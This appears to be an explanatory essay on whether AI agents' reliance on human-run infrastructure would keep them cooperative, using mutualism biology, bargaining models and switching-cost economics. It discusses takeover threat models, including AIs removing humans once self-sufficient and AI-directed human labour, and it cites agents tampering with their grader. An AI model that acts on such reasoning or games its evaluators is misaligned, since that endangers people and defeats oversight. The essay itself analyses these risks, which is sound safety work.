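# Switching costs and dependence on human-built infrastructure as a tie between AI agents and humans

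## The claim that dependence would bind AI agents to humans

An AI system in use today is a program running on specialised chips, usually in a data centre. The chips need electricity from a grid, and the grid needs power plants, transmission lines and fuel. The chips also give off heat, so the data centre needs pumps, fans and water. Repair crews replace dead chips, cables and transformers, and factories make the spare parts from materials that miners dig up. The program was trained on text, images and recordings that people made, and it runs on operating systems and network software that people wrote and still patch. Somebody pays for all this through a bank. Contracts, property law and permits let the owner build on the site, buy the power and keep the machines.

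Some writers conclude from this list that dependence would protect humans. If AI agents (AI systems that pursue goals over many steps and act through tools, software or machines) need all these things, and humans supply them, then the agents would have a reason to keep humans alive and on good terms. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a mathematical study of how the two populations could shape each other, begins with Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines will "treat us kindly" because they depend on us as we depend on the lower animals. *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues more bluntly that AIs that exterminated humans would lose their electricity and so commit mass suicide. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith makes a version of the argument about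 wages: human work may stay worth paying for even if AI outdoes people at every task, because the supply of AI is limited. Smith has since added that the law should stop AI from using up the energy and land that people need to live, which concedes that being worth hiring may not be enough protection.

These writers make claims of different strengths. The research group AI Impacts defends a modest version, in which an AI with long-term goals would risk its own future if it killed everyone before testing that it could run its whole supply chain alone. This would give the AI a reason to delay killing humans, but it would take a longer argument to show that the AI had a lasting reason to keep them as partners.

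### Selection among AI systems

The dependence argument is needed only if AI systems can't be relied on to do what their owners want. Competition is one reason to doubt that they can. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that the AI systems that spread most will tend to be those that promote their own spread, and that these will cooperate with humans only when doing so benefits them.

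In this argument, selection can act on software as well as living things. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, holds that AI systems will meet all three. They differ in goals and abilities. Developers build new models from the code, data and designs of old ones, and rivals imitate whatever works. Firms and users then run more copies of the systems that serve them best. Web browsers went through the same process, without any intentions of their own, when Chrome spread and Internet Explorer died out. Hendrycks likewise calls behaviour "selfish" when it increases a system's own spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. He imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other so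 entangled in daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance. Owners will tend to leave the second one running.

Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms that produce cooperation among animals and concludes that most of them would not help humans with AI. An AI has reason to return favours only while humans have favours to give, and he notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. He also expects selection to work against AIs that rely heavily on humans, because systems that can act without waiting for people will be more efficient. He thinks that designing AI systems so that their spread depends on human wellbeing might help for a while, but he considers this an artificial restraint that evolutionary pressure may eventually overcome.

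In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary of a paper he wrote with the philosopher Simon Friederich, Boudry (2025) accepts that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but denies that selfishness follows. He argues that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and breed at different rates, yet most are friendly because breeders decide which dogs have puppies and seldom choose ones that attack people. An animal counts as domesticated when humans control its reproduction. By that test, present AI systems are domesticated too, because designers, customers and regulators decide which models continue, and they want obliging ones. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) similarly assumes that in the near term humans decide which systems get computing power. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the most conspicuous selection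 pressure on today's leading systems is gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a model in small steps toward a set objective.

Boudry is largely right about the present. But breeders can select only on what they can see, a limit Darwin noted in a passage Boudry quotes. Lo and Zhao point to a 2026 evaluation at the AI company OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. If AI agents behave well only when they are tested, selecting on test results does not select for good behavior in general. Boudry also agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could become quite dangerous if they competed without humans selecting among them. Human control over copying is one of the ways AI systems depend on humans, so much of the disagreement is about how long that dependence will last.

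### Mutualism, reciprocity and partner choice

Three terms from the study of cooperation recur in this debate, and they are easy to confuse.

Mutualism is a relation between two species or kinds of agent in which both gain. A bee takes nectar from an apple tree and carries the tree's pollen to the next one, and neither has to remember or judge the other. The gain is measured against life without the partner. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows why this baseline matters. Bargaining guarantees each party only what it would get if the talks broke down. If one party can harm the other, the threatened party may be guaranteed less than it had before they met. A shopkeeper who pays protection money is better off than if he refused, but worse off than if the racketeers had never come. Such an arrangement can be peaceful and stable without being mutualism.

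Reciprocity means helping someone who has helped you or is likely to help you later. For example, one neighbour lends a ladder and later borrows a drill. Reciprocity can also work through reputation, when people help those they know to be helpful. Either way, the other side must have something to offer later.

Partner choice means selecting, keeping or leaving partners according to what they offer, as when customers who find a bakery's bread stale go to another bakery. Partner choice requires leverage, which Mohseni, following biologists, describes as the ability to withhold something the partner needs.

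The claim that dependence would bind AI agents to humans relies heavily on partner choice. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had offered a string of verbal arguments where a formal model would have been more useful. Lo and Zhao have now built one. In it, some instances of an AI system spend part of their resources on a service to humans, while others spend everything on copying themselves. If the service makes human society richer and better able to support AI, every AI lineage (a model with its copies and descendants) benefits, including those that contributed nothing. The helpful lineage has therefore used its own resources to benefit its competitors, so dependence on humans alone gives helpfulness no advantage.

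Helpfulness survives in the model for a different reason. Instances of one lineage share software and hardware, so a single fault can bring down many of them together. If humans then prefer to restore the systems that served them well, helping humans is a disadvantage in ordinary years but an advantage after a disaster. Lo and Zhao derive two limits on this effect when restoration is all that humans provide. First, humans must distinguish helpful systems from others with a certain minimum accuracy. Below that threshold, selection favours no helpfulness at all, even among AI lineages that cannot restore themselves. Second, if AI lineages become good enough at restoring themselves, helpfulness disappears however accurately humans choose. Choosing well also takes effort and benefits everybody, so people are tempted to leave it to others. These results come from a model, not from observations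 of actual AI systems, but they show that AI systems' dependence on humans is not enough to conclude that they will treat humans well.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the hopeful claim looks like this.

1. The need premise: AI agents need things that only humans or human-run systems now supply.
2. The cost premise: replacing that supply costs AI agents more than keeping it.
3. The treatment premise: keeping the supply requires treating humans well, not merely controlling them or their property.
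4. The duration premise: the other three premises stay true long enough to protect humans.

Therefore AI agents have a lasting reason to keep humans as partners.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If the need premise is false, AI agents need humans no more than humans need ravens, and there is no dependence for the other three premises to apply to. The need premise is the easiest to grant at present. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems.

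If the cost premise fails, an AI agent's dependence on humans becomes a motive for getting rid of them. A reader replying to *The AI Apocalypse Myth* gave the example of Uber, which could not earn money without its drivers but also had to pay them, and tried to develop driverless cars.

Without the treatment premise, dependence does not imply good treatment, as livestock show. Farmers need their animals, find them hard to replace and have kept them for thousands of years, yet battery hens have gained little from this. This is a problem for Butler, who used our dependence on the lower animals as his comparison. Grace (2023) examines the saying "we don't trade with ants" and thinks it is mostly wrong about why we don't. The saying combines two reasons, that ants have nothing we need and that we could simply take it if they did. Only the second concerns treatment, and it would still apply if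 ants became useful.

The horse illustrates the duration premise. While people depended on horses to pull carts and ploughs, owners had good reason to feed, shoe and rest them. Then motor vehicles became cheaper and better, and the number of horses fell steeply, which required no ill will towards them.

Mohseni's model makes the treatment premise more exact. Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. The AI works at full productivity only if humans get at least a share x̄, enough to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Below that share its productivity drops to a fraction θ, so that θ = 0 means full dependence on humans and θ = 1 full independence. Humans need a share x_h to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI cares nothing for humans, a division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists exactly when

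θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

Suppose that AI makes resources in human hands three times as productive. With the payoff function Mohseni uses in his computations, humans then need a third of the total to match their old position. If x̄, the share needed to keep the work going, is no larger than a third, then no division is good for both sides once the AI can keep two thirds of its productivity without human help. An AI at that point is still far from independent. Its capability affects the condition only through how much human help it can do without. Even when a mutually good division exists, the parties may not settle on it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power may give humans little more than x̄, which may be much less than they had before.

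Mohseni concludes that mutualism cannot replace alignment, in which an AI actually shares human aims. One of his premises, that human leverage fades as AI grows more capable, in effect contradicts the duration premise. He acknowledges that he is assuming this. If new tasks for humans keep appearing, as some economists think possible, the dependence need not end.

### Humans, things humans built, and things humans must keep running

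The phrase "human-built infrastructure" covers several relations, and the hopeful claim often gains strength by sliding from one to another.

An AI agent depends on humans when it needs what a living person does or knows. Chip-making is the standard example. AI Impacts notes that much of the relevant knowledge is in engineers' heads and passed on through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have struggled to copy it. An agent that needs these engineers has some reason to care whether they come to work and do their jobs properly.

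Depending on things humans built is different from depending on humans. A concrete hall, a finished chip and a stored library of text can all be used after their makers are gone, just as drivers today still follow the routes of Roman roads. However great an AI agent's need for such objects, that need alone gives it a reason to keep the objects but not to keep people.

The things humans must keep running fall between these. If everybody vanished tonight, the data-centre building would stand for decades. With power, the chips inside would last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts, but the power would fail sooner because the grid depends on people to operate the plants and replace broken parts. An AI agent therefore has a reason to keep people, but only those who do the upkeep. Tens of millions of people are still a small fraction of humanity, so even a firm need for maintenance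 crews gives no direct protection to a retired teacher in a country with no chip factories.

The crews themselves may not be safe from bad treatment. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on humans for important physical tasks. She and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee hopes people would not put up with this, but he accepts that it could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. These workers would have less bargaining power than an engineer whose knowledge exists nowhere else, because they would be much easier to replace.

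An object can also move from one category to another. Humans must keep a power station running only until machines can run and repair it, and after that it is just something humans once built. Once machines can run and repair all the infrastructure that AI systems need, the result is what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning systems with enough physical infrastructure to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. Courts and banks could change in the same way if AI systems came to staff them, a process that some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

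## Partner fidelity feedback and how it differs from reciprocity and sanctions

The treatment premise would be easiest to defend if AI agents that harmed humans were themselves harmed as a result. Biologists call this kind of mechanism partner fidelity feedback. A benefit given to a partner returns to the giver because the two stay associated and the partner's success raises the giver's own. *I'll get mine, Jack*, the Harvard Gazette's 2010 report on research described below, compares it to employment, since workers tend to do better when their firm is healthy.

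James Bull and William Rice distinguished partner fidelity feedback from partner choice in 1991, and Joel Sachs and colleagues built a wider classification on that distinction in 2004. *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* (Shou, 2015) quotes their definition, which requires that exchanges between the partners "last long enough that a feedback operates". Someone who fails to help a partner then eventually suffers, because the partner grows weak or dies.

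Partner fidelity feedback differs from reciprocity because neither side has to respond to what the other did. A weakened partner has less to give. Feedback also needs the parties to stay together, while partner choice can work between parties who meet only once. Punishment differs from feedback because the punisher accepts a loss to make a cheat worse off. By-product benefits come from things the giver would do anyway, as when egrets eat the insects that grazing cattle stir up. Grazing is worthwhile for the cattle whether or not the egrets do well, whereas under feedback the giver's return comes from its partner's success.

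### Symbionts that pass from parent to offspring

The clearest case is a symbiont (an organism that lives in or on another, its host) that the host passes to its offspring. Mitochondria, the structures in our cells that release energy from food, descend from bacteria and usually pass from mother to child in the egg. A mitochondrion that does less for the cell and copies itself more will outnumber the others in that cell. But a person whose cells are full of such mitochondria is less healthy and has fewer children, and the mitochondria have no other route into the next generation.

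Feedback therefore has to outweigh the advantage that cheats have inside each host. Shou gives a numerical example in which a helper leaves one offspring and enables every other member of its group to leave one more, while a cheat leaves two and helps nobody. A group of five helpers and one cheat produces 32 offspring, 25 of them helpers. A group of one helper and five cheats produces 16, one of them a helper. The helpers' share falls in both groups, from 83 to 78 per cent and from 17 to 6 per cent, but rises from 50 to 54 per cent across the two groups combined, because the group with more helpers produces twice as many offspring. If each group had started with three helpers and three cheats, the helpers' share would have fallen to 37.5 per cent. Helpers must therefore not only stay with the host but also live mostly with other helpers, so that the benefits they create go mainly to helpers.

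### A model from employment contracts

Many hosts get their symbionts from the environment rather than from their parents. Rhizobia, for example, are soil bacteria that live in nodules, which are swellings on the roots of soybeans and other legumes. They turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. Each seedling picks up its bacteria from the soil, so a cheating strain need not share the fate of the plant's descendants. Many biologists concluded from this that plants must have evolved to punish cheats.

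Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2010), in *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism*, examined that conclusion with the economics of employment. The host is the employer and the symbiont the worker. The symbiont either cooperates, at some cost to itself, or cheats. The host then responds to the result, for example by feeding a nodule or shutting it down, and the symbiont's reproduction depends on that response. In the usual textbook form of such a contract, cooperation pays the worker when

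(p − q)(R − r) > c.

Here p is the chance of a good result if the worker cooperates, and q is the chance if it cheats. The worker receives R after a good result and r after a bad one, and it gives up c to cooperate. With p = 0.9, q = 0.3, R = 10 and r = 2, the worker does better by cooperating as long as c is less than 4.8.

Both feedback and sanctions can satisfy this inequality, but they differ in what sets r. Under feedback, the host puts into a failing part of its body whatever best serves its own future growth, just as it would if drought or a caterpillar had done the damage. Under sanctions, as Weyl and colleagues define them, the host detects cheating and cuts r further than its own growth would warrant, giving up some growth to make cheating unattractive. This requires what economists call commitment, meaning that the host carries out a threat even when doing so no longer benefits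 it. In Weyl and colleagues' coevolutionary model, such sanctions were unlikely to arise from scratch. Weyl told the Harvard Gazette that he had set out to prove the sanctions theory right, and that every model he made of it conflicted with the evidence.

One way to distinguish partner fidelity feedback from sanctions is to look at failures that no cheat caused. Yucca moths pollinate yucca flowers and lay eggs in them, and the larvae eat some of the seeds. If moths lay too many eggs in a flower, the plant tends to drop it and the larvae die. Yuccas also drop flowers that experimenters have damaged by hand, so this may be a general response to damage rather than a punishment for cheating.

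The legume evidence is more complicated. For *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism* (2003), Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues replaced the air around soybean roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen, so that normally cooperative bacteria had no nitrogen to convert. The soybeans penalised these bacteria in experiments on whole plants, half root systems and single nodules. Weyl and colleagues answer that plants also shut nodules down when the soil offers nitrogen that takes less energy to obtain, even though the bacteria at first go on supplying it. It would be odd to punish bacteria that are still cooperating, but a plant that puts its resources where they bring the most benefit should shut those nodules down.

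Later fertiliser experiments support this only in part. *How do less expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions* reports that nitrate eliminated the difference in nodule size between a mediocre strain and a better one. Nitrate also reduced the carbon that the mediocre strain stored, which may have removed any benefit it gained from fixing less nitrogen. But *Efficiency of partner choice and sanctions in Lotus is not altered by nitrogen fertilization* reports that another legume kept discriminating between strains when fertilised.

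The nitrogen case is uncomfortable if AI agents are in the plant's position and humans are in the bacteria's, because the bacteria lose their place without having cheated. Feedback gives a host reason to support a useful partner only until the host can get the same benefit with fewer resources. The partner's past good service doesn't oblige the host to keep supporting it after that.

### The dispute over sanctions

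Kiers and three other biologists objected that Weyl and colleagues had misread the literature they criticized. Most biologists used "sanctions" to mean that a plant sends its resources to whichever partners benefit it most, and that cheats suffer as a side effect. They did not mean punishment that also harms the plant. Jandér, Herre and Simms (2012) use the word this way. Kiers and colleagues also doubted a model with one symbiont per host. A legume houses many bacteria, and several moths may lay eggs in the same yucca flower, so dropping the flower can also kill the offspring of moths that did not cheat.

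In *Reply to Kiers et al*, Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011) largely agreed with their critics about the biology but used the term "feedback" for what Kiers calls a sanction. They answered the objection about numbers by pointing out that plants are modular. A plant can drop one flower or starve one root while keeping the rest, so its response can still target the symbionts that did the damage. They conceded that this is harder when different symbionts share a module, since an honest moth escapes the response only if its eggs aren't laid alongside a cheat's.

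*Let the right one in* also separates sanctions from feedback by their evolutionary history. It reserves "sanction" for a response that evolved to maintain the mutualism, and "feedback" for an older, general response to setbacks. Shou doubts that experiments on damaged flowers can decide between them, because evolution could have connected a new cheat detector to the old damage response. The yucca evidence is therefore weaker support for feedback than it first appears. Shou's own solution is to classify the response according to which living unit one is looking at. The plant as a whole seems to choose among groups of larvae, but at the level of a single flower, the larvae have ruined the home they depend on, which is feedback.

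For AI agents, the point about modules matters more than the point about words. Suppose an AI system runs in a data centre with its own power station and repair crew. If it mistreats the crew, its power becomes less reliable, much as larvae die when their flower does. A system that rents computing time in many places, all supplied by a national grid, can mistreat one crew with little effect on itself.

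### Feedback with no choice and no punishment

Feedback is hard to observe by itself in living plants, because they may reward and penalise partners as well as depend on them. The simulation in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (Grasso, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) removes the other mechanisms. It pairs one plant with one mycorrhizal fungus, which lives in roots and trades phosphorus for carbon. Both partners need both elements, but the plant is fully efficient at collecting carbon and the fungus at collecting phosphorus. In each of ten steps, they gather and exchange the elements, and each grows by the amount of whichever element it has less of.

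Write X for the plant's size and Y for the fungus's. In one step the plant grows by

min(αX + εY, (1 − γ)X)

and the fungus by

min((1 − ε)Y, βY + γX).

The numbers α and β give each partner's efficiency, from 0 to 1, at collecting the element it is worse at collecting, which is phosphorus for the plant and carbon for the fungus. The plant gives the fungus a fraction γ of its carbon, and the fungus gives the plant a fraction ε of its phosphorus. A negative fraction means taking rather than giving.

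If both start at size 1, with α = 0.1 and β = 0, then without trade the plant grows by 0.1 and the fungus doesn't grow. If each gives its partner half of the resource it specialises in, both grow by 0.5. Without the extra phosphorus, the plant could have used only a tenth of its carbon, so the half it gave away was surplus. Grasso and colleagues found many situations in which neither partner could gain at the other's expense, whereas much of the older theory assumes that giving always leaves the giver worse off and that a partner can therefore always gain by cheating.

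They then let the fractions evolve for up to 2,000 generations under each of 231 combinations of α and β. A stable mutualism was possible in 66 per cent of the combinations, and in another 8 per cent the partners fluctuated between mutualism and parasitism. A stable mutualism always existed when both efficiencies were 75 per cent or less. When either partner's efficiency was 95 per cent or more, no stable exchange existed and one or both populations died out. Even at lower efficiencies, partners that started by taking from each other could keep damaging each other for brief gains until both went extinct.

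These results show that feedback can be enough, though several features of the model favour it. Each plant faces a single fungus for life, while real plants and fungi can have many partners. The test of stability was lenient, requiring only that one run in 36, started in the middle of the stable region, stay there for 500 generations. Most important for AI, the efficiencies never changed during a run, so no partner could learn to supply itself, whereas AI agents and their developers can work towards self-supply. The 95 per cent figure does not apply directly to chips and power stations, but in Mohseni's bargaining model, too, a division good for both sides disappears before the AI is fully independent. The stable exchange in the simulation was also seldom the best one for either partner, and the less dependent the partners were, the further apart their preferred exchanges were.

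### Whether the conditions hold for AI agents and humans

Feedback needs a long association, benefits that return to the giver, and a partner that the giver cannot easily replace.

A yeast experiment that Shou discusses shows how the length of an association matters. One strain needs adenine and releases lysine, while a second needs lysine and releases adenine. A third strain, a cheat, takes lysine and gives nothing. On a solid surface, the two helpful strains grow into tall mounds together while the cheats stay low at the edges. If the experimenters keep stirring the cells, so that no cell stays beside the same neighbour for long, the cheats do better than the helpers they compete with.

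AI agents are closer to the stirred yeast in some respects. One agent may work for a customer for ten minutes and then stop, and a copy of it may start work elsewhere. If it cares only about finishing its present task, it has no reason to hold back because of a loss that reaches human society next year. A company that sells AI services for decades has a longer relationship with humans, as does an AI agent whose goals extend over decades. The relevant association is between humans and whatever gains or loses in the long run, which may be an agent, a model lineage or a firm.

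We can reasonably assume for now that AI agents cannot easily replace the people who run their supply chain. Replacing them would mostly be a matter of cost and time, so we discuss switching costs next.

The remaining requirement is that benefits return to the giver, and the biological evidence suggests this is hard to meet when a host has many partners. Sharp and Foster (2022), in *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, modelled hosts that carry many competing microbes, as humans do in the gut. They use a number, R, to measure how closely the microbes in a host resemble one another. With one strain, R is 1, and everything the host gives back goes to cells that share the helpful trait. With ten equally common strains, R is 0.1, and for every helpful cell that shares the reward, nine cells that did not help share it too. Cooperation then survives only if the benefits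 are large compared with what a cell gives up to help.

The problem is worse when microbes reproduce much faster than their host. A human generation takes about thirty years, while gut bacteria can divide within hours, so the bacteria compete for many generations before the host's reproduction can reward the cooperative ones. In the model, this destroys cooperation under a wide range of conditions. AI developers replace their models much faster than societies rise or decline, so selection could likewise favor uncooperative AI systems before the damage they did to human society affected them.

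Sharp and Foster found that cooperation recovers under host control, where a host favours helpful microbes and suppresses others, as an immune system does. Fast-breeding microbes then become an advantage because the host's selection has more generations to act on. But host control fails if microbes can keep the trait that the host checks while dropping the help that used to come with it, much as the agents in OpenAI's evaluation targeted their grader.

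### Dilution among many agents

Sharing a supply of power, parts and labour weakens each AI agent's incentive to avoid harming the humans who provide it. Suppose that an agent can gain 1 unit by diverting electricity from a town where power-station workers live, and that the harm to them causes a loss of 100 units to the shared supply. If N agents draw on that supply equally, the agent responsible bears 100/N units of the loss.

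With N = 1, the agent loses 100 to gain 1, so causing harm leaves it worse off. With N = 100, it breaks even. With N = 1,000, it loses only 0.1 and has a net gain of 0.9, while the other 999 agents bear nearly all the loss. If all thousand cause the same harm and the losses add up, each gains 1 and loses 100. They would all be better off if none caused harm, yet each does better by causing it, whatever the others do. Economists see the same pattern in overfishing. AI agents can therefore need humans collectively without any single agent having reason to treat humans well.

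The feedback depends on the agent's share of the loss, and real shares are unequal. In this example, an agent that draws more than 1 per cent of the supply would lose more than it gained. The feedback could therefore persist among a few dozen AI systems of similar size, even without any agreement between them, but not among thousands of small independent agents.

A thousand copies of a model count as one agent here if they all care about the same long-run outcome, since each treats the loss to the others as its own. Copies that each care only about their own task are separate agents, however similar their software. Selection can also make copies stop sharing a goal, because a copy that ignores the common loss may spread faster than one that doesn't.

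A coordinated group can restore the feedback among its members. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 agents pool their gains and losses. If any member commits a harmful act, the group loses 20 and gains 1, so it has reason to forbid the act. The group would also have reason to spend up to 20 to prevent the same act by an outsider. To do so, it would have to notice harmful acts, trace them to the agents responsible, and stop or penalise those agents. One dominant system with a fifth of the supply would have the same incentive and fewer problems of internal discipline.

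But the agent would be protecting the supply, so even a sole agent (N = 1) could gain by harming people whose work it doesn't need. A dominant system also has more reason than a small agent to pay for machines that replace human workers, because it would keep more of the savings. Once machines could replace 99 of the 100 units lost, a sole agent would only break even by holding back.

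## Switching costs and sunk investments

An AI agent might keep its human repair crews even if robots could do the repairs more cheaply. It would first have to buy the robots, rebuild the machine halls around them and test them, and the savings might never cover that expense. Economists call the one-off cost of changing partners, suppliers or technologies a switching cost. Switching costs can keep a partnership going after its original advantage has gone, so the cost premise can hold even when humans are no longer the cheapest workers.

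### When to stay and when to switch

Let S be the switching cost, a the amount the agent would save each year after switching, and r its discount rate, which measures how much less it values a gain that comes a year later. At a rate of 10 per cent, 110 next year is worth 100 today. A saving of a that continues every year is then worth a/r today, because a deposit of a/r at interest rate r would pay out a every year. The agent does better to stay with its partner as long as

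S > a/r.

Suppose replacing the human crews with robots has a one-off cost of 300, and r is 10 per cent. If the robots would save 20 a year, the saving is worth 200 today, so the agent keeps the crews even though they cost it 20 a year more. If the robots would save 40 a year, the saving is worth 400, so the agent switches. If the switching cost fell to 150, a saving of 20 a year would be enough for it to switch.

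The discount rate matters as much as the annual saving and the switching cost. At 5 per cent, a saving of 20 a year is worth 400, so the agent switches even at a cost of 300. Patience therefore hurts humans here, although it helps them under partner fidelity feedback. An agent that cares only about today's task would never install the robots, but a patient one has a reason to pay 300 now for decades of savings.

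The rule also has little bearing on the treatment premise. Replacing every electrician with a robot may cost 300, while replacing one electrician with another costs very little, so the switching cost protects the use of human crews but not any particular worker. And if the crews can't find other work, the agent can save its 20 a year by cutting their pay, with no switching cost.

### Money already spent

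A sunk investment is spending that nobody can recover by leaving. It is easily confused with a switching cost because the same purchase often creates both. According to *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer's (2007) survey of the economics of switching, a customer faces a switching cost when it has made an investment specific to its current seller and would have to repeat that investment for a new one.

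Suppose an AI agent has spent 500 on training its human crews, writing manuals for them and fitting its halls with ladders and walkways. If robots can use the same manuals and ladders, the agent has nothing to replace, and the 500 should not affect its decision. If the robots need new software and wider doors at a cost of 300, the 300 should affect the decision, and by the same amount even if the old ladders had been free. Past spending ties a rational agent to its human crews only through the new spending that switching would require. It does give the crews an advantage, because the agent now has to weigh only their running costs against the cost of installing and running robots.

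Farrell and Klemperer also separate learning costs from transaction costs. A firm that pays to close one bank account and open another will pay again if it moves back. A firm that has learned to use a second software package can switch between the two without further learning costs. Much of the cost of replacing human crews is probably a learning cost. Once AI agents had learned to run one power station with robots, they could copy the knowledge to other sites, and their threat to leave would become more credible everywhere.

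Estimates of real switching costs vary widely. The survey reports estimates of about 4 per cent of the loan for Norwegian bank customers and between 0 and 11 per cent of the average balance for Finnish bank accounts. Households that switched breakfast cereals behaved as if the change cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand. A cereal buyer has no equipment to replace and nothing to learn, so a cost that large presumably reflects habit.

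### Sunk-cost tests on language models

People often stick with a failing project because of what they have already spent on it, a mistake known as the sunk-cost fallacy. If AI agents have picked up this habit from human writing, they might stay with human partners even when leaving would serve their own interests better. Several recent experiments have tested language models for the fallacy, with mixed results.

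In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave OpenAI's model o4-mini a business exercise that psychologists devised in the 1970s. Acting as a finance executive, the model put $10 million into one of two divisions, and later divided another $20 million between them. In the original exercise, people gave a failing division the most money when they had chosen it themselves. The model gave a failing division it had chosen $4.65 million on average, and a successful one $14.41 million. It gave the failing division slightly more, $5.18 million, when a predecessor had made the first choice.

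Two other versions of the exercise had very different results. Pairs of models that discussed the decision as equals stayed with the failing division in 99.2 per cent of trials, compared with 46.2 per cent when one model decided and the other only advised. In the last version, the prompt told the model it was a vice-president who had championed a declining division for over twenty years, held stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce while paying for a child's college education. The model gave that division about 69 per cent of a $50 million budget.

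Neither result is good evidence of a sunk-cost fallacy. The figures for the paired models are inconsistent. The two groups gave the consumer division 46.2 and 99.2 per cent of the money on average, so the overall average should be about 73 per cent, but Barkett and colleagues report 48.7. The vice-president's options gave him a selfish reason to fund the division regardless of past spending.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. The tests used both textbook stories and invented ones, and only some of the prompts named the effect. In comparable experiments on people, past spending raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. Bose also cites an earlier study in which the effect was weak or negligible in all eight models tested.

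Stories about investments may be too familiar to models to be a good test of how agents behave at work. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had agents search small collections of invented documents for an answer that required linking four facts. Before an agent started, they filled its record with either ten searches down a dead end or ten irrelevant searches of about the same length. Eight of the nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the dead-end searches than after the irrelevant ones. For seven of them, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. For the eighth, Qwen3-Next, the share of trials in which it switched fell from 87 to 23.5 per cent.

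Two details count against reading this as a sunk-cost effect, although it looks more like one. The earlier searches used none of the agent's allowance of twelve calls, so it had spent nothing. Xiao and Yu also detected no difference between describing the searches as the agent's own and attributing them to a previous assistant, whereas personal responsibility is a large part of the effect in people. The agents may simply have continued in the direction of the searches in their records.

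Models also differ in how long they persist with a goal they should drop. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested them with a fishing game that psychologists use to measure this persistence in people. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people do, while other models' persistence varied between the extremes.

It would be unwise to count on the sunk cost fallacy for protection. Whether an AI agent commits it depends on the model and the prompt, and the fallacy favours whatever the agent has most recently invested in. An agent that reasoned this way after spending a fortune on unreliable robots would keep spending money on them when it ought to go back to human crews.

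### Uncertainty and the option to wait

A rational agent may also stay after a/r has risen above S. Dixit (1992) observes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that firms wait to invest until prices are well above costs, and that they also stay in business for long periods while losing money. He explains this by comparing an investment to a financial option. The chance to postpone an expensive decision until the firm has better information is valuable, and the firm gives it up when it commits.

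Suppose again that the robots cost 300 and r is 10 per cent, and that the robots would save 35 this year. From next year on, they will save either 50 a year or 20 a year. The two are equally likely, and the agent will know which at the end of this year. The average saving is 35 a year, which is worth 350, so the expected gain from switching now is 50. If the agent waits a year, it can switch only if the saving turns out to be 50, when the robots are worth 500 and the gain is 200. The expected gain from waiting is half of 200, discounted by one year, or about 91. Waiting is better because the agent avoids paying 300 for robots that turn out to be worth 200.

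With this much uncertainty, the expected saving has to reach 42.5 a year, rather than the 30 given by the simple rule, before switching at once is as good as waiting. Economists call this effect hysteresis. An arrangement outlasts the conditions that produced it, so we can't predict from present costs alone which arrangement we will find.

Hysteresis works in both directions. Suppose that after the robots took over, hiring and training human crews again would cost 100. Ignoring uncertainty, the agent would return to humans only if they became more than 10 a year cheaper than robots. As long as robots are less than 30 a year cheaper and humans are less than 10 a year cheaper, it keeps whichever it already uses. Uncertainty widens this range at both ends, which favors whichever workforce is in place, human crews at first and robots after the switch.

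Uncertainty can also lead people to quit early. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, studied research projects with unpredictable results and found that a firm may abandon such a project quickly as its prospects decline, sometimes while it still has a positive expected profit. If a firm abandoned a project to develop repair robots in this way, human repair crews would benefit.

AI agents would have plenty to be uncertain about. Nobody has run a national power grid with machines alone, and when AI Impacts argues that an AI should not kill everyone before testing its supply chain, it is in effect arguing for keeping an option open. But the agent can learn more without giving up the option, for example by running one data centre with robots while people look after the others. Waiting also loses its value if it is dangerous. An agent that expects humans to switch it off next year has little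 to gain from learning more about robots by then.

### Locked-in customers and new arrivals

Most research on switching costs concerns how sellers treat customers who would find it expensive to leave. In the simplest model that Farrell and Klemperer describe, two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs 100 in each period, and switching firms costs the customer 30. In the second period, the firm that already has the customer can charge just under 130, because switching to a rival that charges 100 would cost the customer 130 in total. Both firms foresee this, so they compete for the customer in the first period by cutting their price to 70, which is 30 below cost.

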